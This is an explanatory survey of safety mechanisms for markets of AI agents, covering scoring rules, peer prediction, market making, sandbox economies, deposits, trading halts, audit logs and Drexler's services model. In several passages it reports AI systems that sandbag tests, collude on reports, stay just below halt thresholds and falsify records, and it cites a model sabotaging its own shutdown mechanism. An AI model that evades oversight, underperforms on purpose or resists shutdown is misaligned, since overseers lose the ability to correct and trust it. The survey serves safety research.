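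In a market, such feedback may never reach the agent responsible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that misreads a vendor's page and orders the wrong supplies. The mistake affects rival vendors, and perhaps workers who rely on the supplies for their safety, none of whom agreed to let the agent place orders. It is hard to decide who should pay, because the vendor's page, the model and the person who authorized the agent all contributed. Unlike a clerk, who would place one bad order, the agent may repeat the order until somebody corrects the page or stops the agent.

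## Paying for honesty when an agent's aims are unknown

In these simulated markets, agents lied to suppliers and car buyers when lying was profitable. A principal could try to make honesty more profitable than lying. If this worked, an agent could be useful and truthful even if its aims had little to do with its principal's.

Economists call the difficulty of getting someone with different interests to act for you the principal–agent problem. In the version in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026), the agent receives its own benefit from an action plus whatever the principal pays for it, and the principal receives its own benefit minus the payment. Suppose a careful job is worth $10 to the principal and a hasty one $4, but the hasty job is worth $2 more to the agent. If the principal pays $3 for careful work, the agent gains $1 by being careful, and the principal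 keeps $7 instead of $4.

The principal has to know that $2 is the margin to beat and be able to tell careful work from hasty work. Helou addresses the first difficulty by having the principal try different payments, learn which ones change the agent's behaviour, and then use those. Helou proves that the combined welfare of principal and agent approaches the best possible level over time, provided the agent explores and learns from its rewards reasonably well. An agent that recognised it was being tested this way could still hold out for a larger payment than it needs.

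### Scoring a forecast

The second difficulty is easier to solve when the principal wants information and can check it later. Suppose it asks how likely a program is to pass a test, and pays the agent, in dollars,

1 − (outcome − report)²

The outcome is 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails. If the agent believes the chance is 70% and reports *r*, it expects to earn

0.7 × (1 − (1 − *r*)²) + 0.3 × (1 − *r*²) = 0.79 − (*r* − 0.7)²

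The last term is zero only when *r* is 0.7, so the agent does best by reporting 70%, which earns it 79 cents on average. Reporting 90% would earn 75 cents, and reporting 100% would earn 70. A payment rule under which honest forecasts earn the most is called a proper scoring rule. This rule needs the square to be proper. If the principal paid 1 minus the plain distance between outcome and report, the agent would expect to earn 0.3 + 0.4*r*, so it would report 100%.

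The rule also rewards gathering information. An agent that knew the outcome for certain would earn the full dollar, so a check that settles the question is worth up to 21 cents.

An agent with a stake in the answer will distort its report, but only by a limited amount. Suppose an agent's belief is 70%, and it would gain 20 cents from moving the principal's belief from 0% to 100%, and proportionally less from a smaller shift. If the principal pays up to $1 for accuracy, the agent does best by reporting 80%. If the principal multiplies the payment by ten, the best report falls to 71%. In general, the report exceeds the agent's belief by *k*/(2Λ), where *k* is the agent's stake and Λ is the maximum payment. With a stake of $100, the principal would need to offer up to $5,000 to keep the distortion to one percentage point.

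A scoring rule can only get an agent to report what it believes. The models in MarketBench would have forecast their own success poorly even if they had reported their beliefs accurately.

### Hidden aims and hidden abilities

Scoring a forecast doesn't control what the agent does next. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study agents that act as well as report, and whose aims and abilities are unknown. In their model, an agent's "type" is what it wants, can do and knows. The agent first reports its type, for instance through its results in tests before deployment. The mechanism then sets a plan and a schedule of rewards, which may forbid some actions outright. The agent then learns more about the situation and acts.

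The main assumption is that an agent can hide an ability but cannot fake one. For example, a model that can solve hard equations can pretend it can't, but a model that can't solve them will fail a test even if it claims it can.

Bergemann and colleagues use this assumption to prove a version of the revelation principle that covers actions as well as reports. If a designer can achieve an outcome with some system of tests, messages and rewards, it can also achieve it with a mechanism under which each agent does best by reporting its type honestly and then following the plan. The reasoning is the same as for haggling, except that lying now means imitating another type, which the assumption guarantees the agent could already have done in the original system.

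The principle narrows the designer's search, but it doesn't guarantee a good result. The mechanism has to deter lying, disobedience, and lying to make later disobedience profitable. Placing tighter limits on agents that show more ability, for example, fails because capable agents would deliberately underperform. In one of Bergemann and colleagues' models, if more capable agents are also worse aligned, testing them achieves no more than giving every agent the same limit.

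### When agents' reports check one another

With several agents, a designer can compare their reports. The simplest example that Bergemann and colleagues give has two agents and two possible states of the world. As an illustration, suppose the agents inspect a program that is equally likely to be safe or faulty. If it is safe, neither finds a fault. If it is faulty, exactly one of them does, with an equal chance for each. The company wants both agents to approve a safe program and both to reject a faulty one. Each agent prefers to approve in either case, and values doing so at 1 point.

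An agent that finds a fault knows that the other found none. An agent that finds nothing thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other found nothing either. The company can therefore treat each agent's report as a forecast of what the other will report, and score it with a proper scoring rule. The table shows an agent's score.

| | Other agent reports no fault | Other agent reports a fault |
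|---|---|---|
| Agent reports no fault | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Agent reports a fault | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that found nothing expects 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 from saying so and 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 from inventing a fault. An agent that found a fault expects 1 from reporting it and 7/9 from hiding it. Honesty is better by 2/9 in both cases.

The company also deducts 1 point from any agent that approves, which cancels the preference for approving, and it allows only the decision that the two reports call for. It then gets the right decision every time without inspecting the program itself.

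Bergemann and colleagues prove that this method can implement any policy the agents can carry out, but the conditions are demanding. The designer must know what each type of agent believes about the others. Rewards must be free to give and have no upper limit, so that the score can outweigh anything an agent might gain by lying. Types must also differ in their beliefs about their peers, because the expected penalty for a lie is Λ times the squared distance between the true type's beliefs and the claimed type's. If two types differ by one percentage point in the probability they assign to a fault report, that distance is 0.0002, and Λ must be 5,000 to deter a lie worth $1.

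The last condition matters most for alignment. In the example, the company knew the agents' aims but not their findings. When aims are hidden, the method can detect them only if agents with different aims also have different beliefs about other agents. No score of this kind can distinguish a well-aligned agent from a badly aligned one if both have the same beliefs about other agents.

Some experimental evidence supports scoring agents against one another. Bergemann and colleagues cite work by Qiu and colleagues, who used an expert model to predict one model's answer from another's and scored the answers based on these predictions. Training a model on these scores recovered most of the accuracy it had lost through earlier training to deceive.

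A weak agent's report can also be used to correct a stronger agent's bias. Suppose the right action is a number between 0 and 1, and a strong agent always wants to go 0.3 higher. Charging it 0.6 per unit cancels this bias exactly. The human doesn't know the bias, but a weaker monitor might learn it by reading the strong agent's reasoning. If the monitor wants the action to be 0.1 too high, it will report a bias of only 0.2.

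Bergemann and colleagues prevent this by adding two extreme options to the strong agent's menu, priced so that it chooses one only if the monitor has misreported. If the human knows the monitor's bias is at most 0.1, options at 1.6 and −0.6 are extreme enough to keep the monitor honest. But an honest mistake has the same effect as a lie. If every correct action is equally likely and the monitor underestimates the bias by 0.05, the strong agent takes an extreme action 5% of the time. In a safety-critical setting, an extreme action could be the disaster the monitor was meant to prevent.

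### Market making for truth

Many important questions, such as whether a research plan is safe, have no outcome that anyone can check in time. Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed scoring AI systems against what a person would believe after hearing all the relevant arguments. The simplest version handles yes-or-no questions:

1. A predictor states the probability that the person will end up answering yes.
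2. A trader presents the argument that will move this probability furthest, in either direction.
3. The predictor revises its probability, and the trader responds again, until the probability stops moving.
4. The person reads the arguments and gives a final judgement.

Training rewards the predictor for coming close to the person's final judgement and the trader for how far each argument moves the probability. Afterwards, people keep the predictor and discard the trader.

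The predictor works like a market maker, a firm that always quotes a price at which it will trade. Suppose a share pays $1 if the answer is yes and currently costs 40 cents. A trader with evidence that will raise the price to 70 cents can gain 30 cents by buying a share before revealing it. Once no argument can move the price, nobody can profit from revealing more. A stable price should therefore reflect every argument the trader could make.

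Repeated trading addresses a problem with paying for information only once. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which a buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. A seller knows a fact that would raise this to 40%, and some context that would bring it down to 20%. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, the fact alone seems to improve the buyer's forecast about seven times as much as the fact with its context, so the seller leaves out the context. In Hubinger's scheme, once the fact has raised the price to 40%, the trader earns its next reward by supplying the context.

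The trader must care only about its current move, because if it planned ahead, it could release evidence in small pieces to collect more rewards. Paul Christiano had found the same weakness in Katja Grace's earlier scheme for buying the truth from a liar, and concluded that the scheme was untenable. Hubinger argues that almost any approach to alignment needs some restriction on planning, and that it is easier to check whether a model plans at all than how far ahead it plans. He would also let the trader question the version of itself that made an earlier argument, so that it could earn a reward by exposing a lie.

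Hubinger acknowledges that people may find some false arguments more convincing than true ones, in which case the predictor would learn to predict their mistakes accurately. According to a comment published with the proposal, market making is also harder for people than debate. In AI safety via debate, two AI systems argue and a human judge only has to decide which argument is better, whereas in market making the person has to reach the right answer from the arguments. If people could check only one sum of two numbers at a time, a debate about the total of 1,000 numbers would take roughly ten steps, while market making would take roughly a thousand.

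### An experiment with language models

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplified version without a human judge, in which the same language model played both predictor and trader. The predictor gave an answer, its reasons and a probability, and the trader then made the argument it expected to move that probability most. The exchange ended after ten answers, or once the last three probabilities were within 20 percentage points of one another.

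They tested 16 models on five sets of questions. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the first answer to the last for six of the models.

| Model | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Scruples (everyday dilemmas) | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, common sense | ETHICS, justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | +7.9 | +5.6 | +6.1 | +7.2 | +2.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | +2.5 | +1.6 | −1.2 | +1.7 | −0.7 |
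| Qwen3 8B | +13.7 | +12.0 | +14.7 | +11.3 | +18.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | +5.7 | +13.0 | +6.2 | +6.9 | +0.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.6 | +0.3 | +1.3 | −3.5 | +0.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | +17.0 | +4.3 | +1.2 | −1.4 | −1.6 |

Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and test, and fell in 22. Medium-sized Qwen models gained the most. Gho and colleagues suggest that the smallest models could not reason well enough to benefit, while the largest had less room to improve. Market making was also up to 8% more accurate than debate, although debate sometimes improved more over its own baseline.

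The baseline was the model's first answer, so some of the gain may come from thinking again. A fairer comparison would let the model reconsider its answer just as often without a trader. More importantly, neither role had a hidden aim, and Gho and colleagues assumed that both took part in good faith. The results suggest that challenging a model often improves its answers, but they are not evidence that payments make an untrustworthy model honest.

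### Payment rewards what someone can measure

Before these papers, Pallavi Sudhir had proposed "marketic agents", AI systems built from many small programs that trade with one another. A critic replied that a market produces whatever it pays for. Human markets often cause harm that nobody intended, and no regulation has fully prevented it. The designer would therefore need a way to pay only for results that are actually good, not ones merely labeled good.

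Pallavi Sudhir replied that people would be the market's customers. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest replacing a fixed reward with bids from "consumers" for the outcomes they want. They also expect markets to make AI systems easier to correct, because anyone who spots a flaw can add a trader that profits by fixing it. The designer of a virtual market writes all its rules, and so might be able to avoid some failures of human markets, such as unpriced harm to outsiders. If any method of checking AI work is effective, customers can buy the information it produces, and agents will learn to expect that.

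This reply depends on how well customers can check the work. If they cannot tell good work from bad, the market will reward whatever looks good to them, and selection by wealth, as in Economy of Minds, will spread it. Bergemann and colleagues similarly conclude that a reward can respond only to differences the evaluator can observe. If the evaluator observes the situation but not the agent's action, rewards can draw out the agent's beliefs but not its aims. If the evaluator observes both exactly, it can set a reward for every combination of the two and get the result it wants. Most real work falls between these cases. For instance, paying whenever a program passes its tests gives the same reward for a repaired program as for one that merely recognises the tests.

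The recursive markets proposed by Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh would improve what customers can observe. A customer's AI model inspects information before buying it, and can first buy further information about whether the offer is misleading. Suppose one seller warns that raw beans are toxic and another adds that boiling removes the toxin. The model must retain the second fact both to decide whether to buy the first and to choose dinner. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that a rational buyer who doesn't yet know what sellers will offer would prefer this procedure to any other that uses only information it has paid for. The procedure can't help if nobody offers the missing fact, and they describe their related scheme for overseeing AI as imperfect. The measurement objection therefore remains, especially for work that people cannot judge even with help.

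### What an agent values and what it can lose

A payment influences an agent only if the agent values it. This is less of a problem during training, because rewards directly strengthen whatever behaviour earned them, whether or not the model "wants" anything. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that talk of an AI system's preferences can be shorthand for consistent behaviour. After training, however, a payment is an offer to an agent whose aims are already fixed. Virtual money costs the operator nothing, but the agent may have no use for it. Real money or computing could serve almost any aim, but the theorem requires large rewards to be free for the operator, and these are not. They also give a badly aligned agent more resources, and an agent powerful enough to take what it wants has less reason to earn it.

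Penalties have a similar limit. The theorem uses infinite penalties, but an agent can lose only what it has. If it has deposited $100 and has a 10% chance of being caught, it risks $10 on average, so the deposit deters only lies worth less than that. Raising the chance of being caught to 50% would deter lies worth up to $50. An operator can also make some actions technically impossible, which is one way to interpret an infinite penalty. This works even if the agent doesn't care about money, but it no longer relies on payment.

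### Agents that coordinate their reports

Scoring agents against other agents' reports relies on those other agents being honest. In the inspection example, each honest agent earns 2/3 of a point on average. If both agree to always report that they found nothing, each earns 7/9, and the company approves every faulty program. In a single round, either agent could earn 1 point instead by breaking the agreement and reporting a fault. But when they work together repeatedly, the calculation used for price-fixing shows that the agreement can last if each values a point tomorrow at least two thirds as much as a point today.

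Dishonesty can be stable even in a single round. If one agent always reports a fault and the other never does, neither gains by changing its own report, and the company rejects every program. Bergemann and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium of their mechanism, but not that it is the only one. They leave mechanisms that also rule out bad equilibria, including collusion, to future work.

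A company could make agreements harder to reach by using models from different developers, changing the pairs often and not telling agents who their partners are. These measures would probably work less well with copies of one model, which might give the same false answer without communicating.

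## Market rules as safety controls

Scores and payments can influence an agent only if someone can check what it did. In a market with millions of agents, nobody can supervise each one. Some researchers therefore want to build safeguards into the market's rules, so that they apply to every agent whatever its aims. Stock exchanges already work partly this way. An exchange controls who may trade, records every deal and suspends trading when prices fall too fast, without needing to know why people trade.

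### Sandbox economies

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues classify sandbox economies by whether somebody designed them and by how permeable they are. The table gives an example of each kind.

| | Little connection to the human economy | Close connection |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | A test market that runs on virtual money | A supervised market whose currency people can exchange for dollars |
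| Arose by itself | Agents trade mostly with each other because dealing with people is impractical | Agents buy and sell in the ordinary economy |

Tomašev and colleagues expect the last of these by default, though it is a sandbox in name only. A completely sealed market would be useless, because agents create value by affecting the outside world. They suggest partial insulation, for example through a separate currency for agents, with some human oversight of exchanges into ordinary money. Their example of the kind of failure that could otherwise spread is the 2010 "flash crash", which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Hadfield and Koh note that automated trading probably made the crash worse.

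A designed market can also give its participants an equal start. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea of an auction in which everyone receives the same budget and bids for shared resources. The result is fair if nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover money to their own, which Dworkin called the envy test. Suppose two users each get 100 credits, and their agents bid for ten hours of computing and ten searches of a private database. At 10 credits per hour and per search, one agent buys all the computing and the other buys all the searches. Each could have afforded what the other bought, so neither user has reason to envy the other, provided the agents understood what their users wanted.

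This reasoning holds only if everyone faces the same prices. If a more capable agent gets computing time for 6 credits an hour while its rival pays 10, equal budgets no longer give them equal opportunities. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that stronger agents may bid more effectively and that people without agents would need some other way to be heard.

They also propose "mission economies", in which markets reward agents for contributing to a shared goal. Critics of similar policies for human economies object that governments oversimplify the goals, favour particular solutions and overlook how progress on one goal damages another. AI agents may also find ways to collect the reward without advancing the goal.

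### General capability in a network

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, apply these ideas to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do. They argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork AGI", a network of specialised agents, whereas most safety research assumes a single system that its developer can test before release. In their example, one agent finds a company's filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends and a fourth combines the results into a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. Cost also favours such a network, because a cheap specialist is often good enough.

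A patchwork AGI might have no launch date, and every agent in it could pass its own safety tests. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that regularly solve a broad range of tasks that no member can solve alone, and for stable clusters in the record of which agents work together. Single models have improved a great deal since they wrote, which makes it less certain that a network would reach AGI before a single model does. The proposed controls don't depend on which comes first, since a market of very capable agents would also need them.

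There are four layers of defence:

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Limit the harm agents can do through trade | Verified identities, deposits, charges for harm, trading halts |
| Baseline agent safety | Keep unreliable agents out | Tests of resistance to attack, a dependable way to stop each agent |
| Monitoring and oversight | Catch what the rules miss | Live risk indicators, human overseers, simulated attacks |
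| Regulation | Enforce the rules from outside | Legal liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power |

The case for several layers depends on whether they fail for different reasons. If each layer misses one dangerous event in ten and the failures are independent, all four miss one in 10,000. If they share a weakness, they could all miss the same one in ten. A shared weakness is quite possible because several of the proposed checks use AI systems to judge other AI systems, and these systems might run on similar models.

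### Who may trade, and how much they may spend

An identity rule is meant to connect each action to someone who can answer for it. Every agent would have a cryptographic key that others cannot forge, and a central directory would link the key to the owner's legal identity. Agents created by other agents would need the same link. The operator would have to verify the owners but would not need any information about the agents' aims. Verification would also make the false identities in Agent Bazaar harder to use.

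A registered agent can still do harm, and knowing its owner helps only if the law makes the owner pay for the harm. Hadfield and Koh point out that few legal systems hold people liable for events they could neither foresee nor control. An owner who tells an agent to make $1 million may foresee little of what follows. The law could instead treat the agent as a legal person, like a company, but the agent would then need assets that a court could seize.

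Admission tests examine the agent itself. Hadfield and Koh compare them to the licences that lawyers need. Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, proposes that an agent's weakest result in adversarial tests should limit what it may do in the market. An agent that resists fraud well but follows instructions planted in web pages would be restricted to small transactions. The operator has to know that test results predict behaviour in the market, which they may not do if the agent recognises the test or its owner later changes the model.

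Safety checks also make agents slower and more expensive, so careful agents could lose customers to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that certified agents could charge more. Buyers would probably pay extra for an agent that won't lose their money, but they have less reason to pay for safety that mainly protects other people.

Spending limits require the least information, since the operator only has to add up payments. They limit the money an agent can lose but not the harm it can do, since even a $5 purchase of the wrong chemical could injure someone. A limit on each agent also does little about failures that many agents share. If 10,000 copies of one model can each spend $100, a mistake they all make can cost $1 million.

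### Deposits and charges for harm

Under a deposit rule, an agent places money in escrow before taking on a high-stakes job and loses the money if an AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently. The overseer has to know what happened and who was at fault. A low chance of detection weakens the deterrent, as the previous section described, and wrong verdicts penalize honest agents. If an overseer wrongly condemns 1% of honest jobs, a $1,000 deposit costs an honest agent $10 per job on average. Agents that earn less than that per job would leave the market, however well they behaved.

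Deposits punish misconduct, but many harms are side effects of ordinary work. Economists' usual answer is a Pigouvian tax, which is a charge for the harm. Suppose an action earns its agent $5 and costs other people $8. It destroys $3 of value, but the agent profits. A charge of $8 would turn the agent's $5 gain into a $3 loss, so a profit-seeking agent would not act. If the operator underestimates the harm and charges only $4, the agent still makes $1 and goes ahead. Overestimating the harm can block worthwhile actions. If an action earns $5 and costs others only $2, a charge of $6 prevents it and loses $3 of value.

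The operator therefore has to estimate the harm from each kind of action, often before anyone has suffered it. The most detailed example in *Distributional AGI Safety* is a database that many agents share. An agent that fills it with repetitive text makes every other agent's searches slower and less accurate. The proposed fee depends on how closely a new entry resembles existing ones, so the fee would be high for an entry that is 95% redundant and very low for a new fact. Similarity is easy to calculate but is an imperfect measure of harm. A second independent confirmation of a fact may be valuable, and an agent could reword old material until it looks new.

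Tomašev and colleagues also consider a tiny tax on every interaction, modelled on proposed taxes on financial trades. It would discourage spam and very rapid haggling without anyone having to estimate how much harm each message does. But it would also tax useful messages.

### Reputation, trading halts, records and shutdown

Reputation rules give agents with good records access to better work. The operator needs a reliable history of past deals, but Hadfield and Koh warn that agents might erase or falsify theirs. They cite a model in which cooperation always breaks down if long-lived participants can do this. A genuine record can also mislead, since an agent might complete a thousand $1 jobs honestly and then cheat on one worth $5,000. A good record on small jobs should therefore not automatically qualify an agent for large ones. *AgentCity* (2026) would forbid agents to buy, sell or transfer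 reputation, but an owner could still transfer it by selling the company that holds the agent.

A trading halt, or circuit breaker, stops or slows activity when an indicator crosses a threshold, such as a jump in the number of transactions or one group's share of the available computing. The response could escalate from a higher fee or a speed limit for a few agents to a pause of the whole market. The operator has to know what normal activity looks like to choose a threshold that doesn't interrupt useful work with false alarms or trigger the halt too late. Agents can also learn to stay just below the threshold, so Tomašev and colleagues would keep the triggers secret and change them, as auditors do.

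Audit records help people find out what went wrong. In the proposed design, each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it. Anyone who alters an old entry changes its code, which then no longer matches the code stored in the next entry, so the tampering is easy to detect. But an agent can still enter a false reason for its decision, and two agents can make an agreement on a channel that the market doesn't record.

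An agent may have passed parts of a job to ten others, which may have hired more, so shutting down the first leaves the rest running. To stop them all, the operator would have to track every subcontract, and some may be outside its market. The operator also cannot count on the agent to cooperate. Hadfield and Koh cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for switching it off. Cutting off an agent's computing or payments from outside is safer than relying on the agent to obey.

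### What the rules cost in a simulation

Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured the effects of several of these rules. Their simulated markets had five to ten agents, most of which followed fixed scripts. Some were honest, and others were opportunistic, deceptive or hostile. Nobody could observe directly whether a deal was beneficial or harmful. The simulation combined signals such as progress on the task and the number of corrections into a score *v* between −1 and 1, and converted the score into the probability that the deal was beneficial:

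*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−2*v*))

For example, a score of 0.5 gives a probability of about 73%. Aiersilan and Savitt use "toxicity" to mean the average probability, 1 − *p*, that an accepted deal was harmful.

In one reported comparison, a market with strict rules had the same toxicity as one without rules, 0.300, but 40.2% less welfare. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules, because the payoffs also differed between the two markets, as did the share of untrustworthy agents. Four of the seven agents were untrustworthy in the market with strict rules, compared with two of five in the other, so the rules may have prevented a worse result.

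Changing one rule at a time gives better evidence. Each figure is an average over five runs, and the last row comes from a different market, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

| Rule | Change | Welfare | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on transactions | None to 30% | 136 to 72 | 0.294 to 0.313 |
| Freezing of harmful agents | Threshold from 0.80 to 0.35 | 147 to 109 | 0.327 to 0.300 |
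| Freezing of harmful agents | Threshold from 0.35 to 0.20 | 109 to 38 | 0.300 to 0.335 |
| Random audits | None to half of all deals | 112 to 107 | 0.299 to 0.300 |
| Fading of past reputation | None to 30% per round | 118 to 108 | 0.292 to 0.303 |
| Charge for estimated harm | None to the full amount | 262 to −68 | 0.315 to 0.315 |

Only the moderate freezing rule clearly made the market safer, and it reduced welfare by about a quarter. The strictest version backfired, probably because the average deal had a 30% chance of being harmful, so a threshold of 20% would freeze ordinary agents along with dangerous ones.

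Welfare collapses under the harm charge partly because of how it is calculated. It appears to be the sum of the agents' own payoffs, so without a charge it leaves out the harm to everyone else. The formula also charges both parties to a deal, so at the full setting it counts the same harm twice. When each party pays half, the harm counts once and welfare is 97. The agents' behaviour never changed, so 97 is probably the best estimate of the market's net value at every level of the charge.

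The charge could not make these agents safer because their scripts did not let them respond to it. A trader that loses money on harmful deals would normally stop making them. In a companion simulation, Aiersilan and Savitt combined the full charge with an adaptive standard for accepting deals. Toxicity fell by 34%, and welfare was much higher than with a fixed standard. The main results are therefore a warning about badly set rules, but weak evidence about how learning agents would react to them.

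Learning agents might also exploit the rules. In another of the simulated markets, three of the eight agents followed scripts that kept them just inside the limits. That market had the highest welfare (355), but its toxicity was 0.353, and every run failed the safety criteria.

### Checking the rules before anyone trades

Simulations test only the situations that happen to arise. Ten orders can reach a market in more than 3.6 million different sequences, and a flaw might appear in only one of them. In *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026) argue that designers should describe a market's core rules mathematically, so they can reason about whole classes of sequences at once. These rules determine which orders match, which take priority and when trading is complete.

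Some desirable properties of a market can be proved. One is that trading never stops while a buyer is offering $11 and a seller is asking $10 for the same thing, since the two could still trade. Other properties depend on how agents exploit the rules. Suppose news raises the value of an hour of computing from $10 to $12. In a continuous market, the fastest agent can buy from a seller who has not yet updated a $10 offer, and gain $2 by being a few milliseconds early. Agents then have a reason to invest in speed, even though this creates nothing of value. If the market instead collects orders for a short interval and treats them as simultaneous, buyers who have seen the news compete on price, and the seller is likely to get close to $12. However, prices no longer adjust continuously.

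Inverso and colleagues conclude in a position paper that harmful behaviour can be a rational response to a bad mechanism, so training the agents better may not be enough. However, a proof that a market matches orders correctly would not show whether the goods are dangerous or the sellers are colluding. Their call for transparency partly conflicts with *Distributional AGI Safety*, which would withhold details of the market's internal design from agents so that they cannot game it. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the trading rules and keep the triggers for investigations secret, as tax authorities do.

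### What payment systems enforce

Agents already spend money in the human economy. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) describes a Mastercard demonstration in which the owner of a snack business gives an agent $400 to create and run an advertising campaign. The agent pays for images, music and advertising space.

Spending limits are the best-developed control. The payments company Stripe issues tokens that restrict each transaction to a particular seller, amount and period, according to its *Agentic commerce*. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced, uses signed documents called "mandates", which also form its audit trail. If the user isn't present at the purchase, an open mandate sets conditions such as a budget and the permitted means of payment. Identity checks are also spreading. Visa has begun using payment credentials to verify agents, as PYMNTS's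 *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reports.

A limit works only if whoever moves the money checks it. With cards, the issuer can check the merchant, the amount and the expiry date before it pays. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) identifies a gap in payments on public blockchains, where the program that transfers the money checks only the details signed by the user's digital wallet. In a common arrangement, these include the recipient and the amount but not the order, so a payment meant for one order can pass as payment for another at the same price.

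These systems mainly establish whether a user authorised a payment, and they do little once an authorised payment goes wrong. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) notes that AP2 does not itself provide for escrow, deposits, reimbursement or dispute settlement. An authorisation check also cannot show whether a purchase harms someone else. Of the controls above, current payment systems therefore cover spending limits and parts of identity and record-keeping. Market-wide halts and charges for harm would need an operator that can see much more than individual payments.

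### Speed, responsibility and pressure to loosen the rules

Agents can make thousands of decisions before a person has read one. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose three tiers of review. Automated overseers flag suspicious activity, a second automated system freezes the accounts or transactions involved and gathers evidence, and human experts see only the hardest cases. Even those may be too many for people to review. A market that handles a million deals a day and sends 0.1% of them to people would need more than 30 full-time reviewers if each case took 15 minutes. If a group of agents deliberately triggered ten times as many alarms, the market would need over 300 reviewers, or the important cases would be hard to find among the rest.

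Responsibility is hard to assign when many parties contribute to a harm, as in the earlier example of the misread vendor page. It is harder still when several agents that each work properly cause harm by interacting. Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a coordinated group of agents as a single legal entity, as the law treats a company. That could work for a stable group with assets, but it is less clear whom a victim would sue if the group dissolved seconds after forming.

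Operators of any sandbox will also face pressure to open it up, because its value comes from its connections to the outside. Suppose each of ten operators can earn $1 million by connecting its market to the human economy, and each connection adds $3 million in expected crash losses, shared equally by all ten. An operator that connects gains $1 million and bears only $300,000 of the expected loss it causes, so all ten connect. Each then earns $1 million but bears $3 million in expected losses. Only a rule that binds all ten would prevent this.

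Payment companies already plan to relax some of their limits. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* says that a person must currently approve every spending request, but that the company intends to let agents spend without approval within limits set by users. This is sensible because approving small purchases is tedious, but it removes a check. Customers may slow the change, since many shoppers still want to make the final click themselves, according to Sataua (2026) in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*.

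A strong central authority could resist such pressure, but it would also be a target, because whoever controls the identity directory and the power to halt trading can exclude rivals or protect favoured agents. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, might capture these functions. Dividing them among several independent bodies would reduce that danger but slow the response to an emergency.

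Nobody has tested the full set of controls on a large market. Aiersilan and Savitt's largest simulation had ten agents, and many of the measures in *Distributional AGI Safety* do not yet exist. *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends supervised trials on limited problems, such as a university's energy grid, a city's delivery vehicles or the water supply of a farming district. Such trials could show whether charges and halts change how learning agents behave. They would be less useful for finding failures that appear only when millions of agents share a model, or when the agents have much more to gain by evading the rules.

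## Whether a market of agents is safer than one powerful agent

Controlling a market of agents takes many mechanisms, most of them untested, and a single very capable agent would be easier to find and switch off. Many safety researchers still worry more about the single agent, because a system that pursues one long-term aim with great skill may treat people's attempts to correct it as obstacles. Spreading the same abilities over many agents could avoid this danger, if together they can still do the work and don't end up acting as one agent.

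### Drexler's case for services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that AI could surpass people at every kind of task without a single powerful agent. People value AI for the work it does, such as translating a contract or designing a spacecraft. Comprehensive AI Services would supply each kind of work through systems built for it.

Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system's task ends once it has translated the text. Knowing more about history, law and engineering would improve its translations, but even vast knowledge wouldn't give it goals that extend beyond the current text. Developers can reinforce this limit by penalising unnecessary computation during training, since planning beyond the current text uses computation without improving the translation.

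No fixed list of services could cover every task, but Drexler's list includes developing new ones. When a customer needs something new, development services would interpret the request, design a system, test it and monitor it after release. AI could speed up AI research in the same way, without any system having to rewrite itself. People could test each finished product before anyone relied on it.

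Separate services also allow people to use one system to check another. One could propose a plan, a second could look for flaws in it, and a third could predict whether people would approve. A client can consult one service without involving its competitor, which is impossible if both are parts of one agent. Drexler adds that a system with fixed behaviour cannot negotiate, so it cannot collude with another system by adapting to that system's plans.

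Drexler concludes that a unified general agent would offer no compelling advantage, but doesn't claim that services are safe. There is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Advanced services would make dangerous agents easier to build, and interacting services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour. Drexler considers agents with open-ended goals, such as making money, a particularly difficult problem.

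This last concession weakens the argument when it is applied to markets. A translation system does its job whether or not anyone pays it, but a trader has to respond to prices, and many of the agents in the experiments above were instructed to maximise profit. An agent with that goal never finishes its task, so a market of such agents has Drexler's division into many systems but not the bounded aims.

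### Can services compete with a unified agent?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the proposal with Drexler and remained sceptical. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

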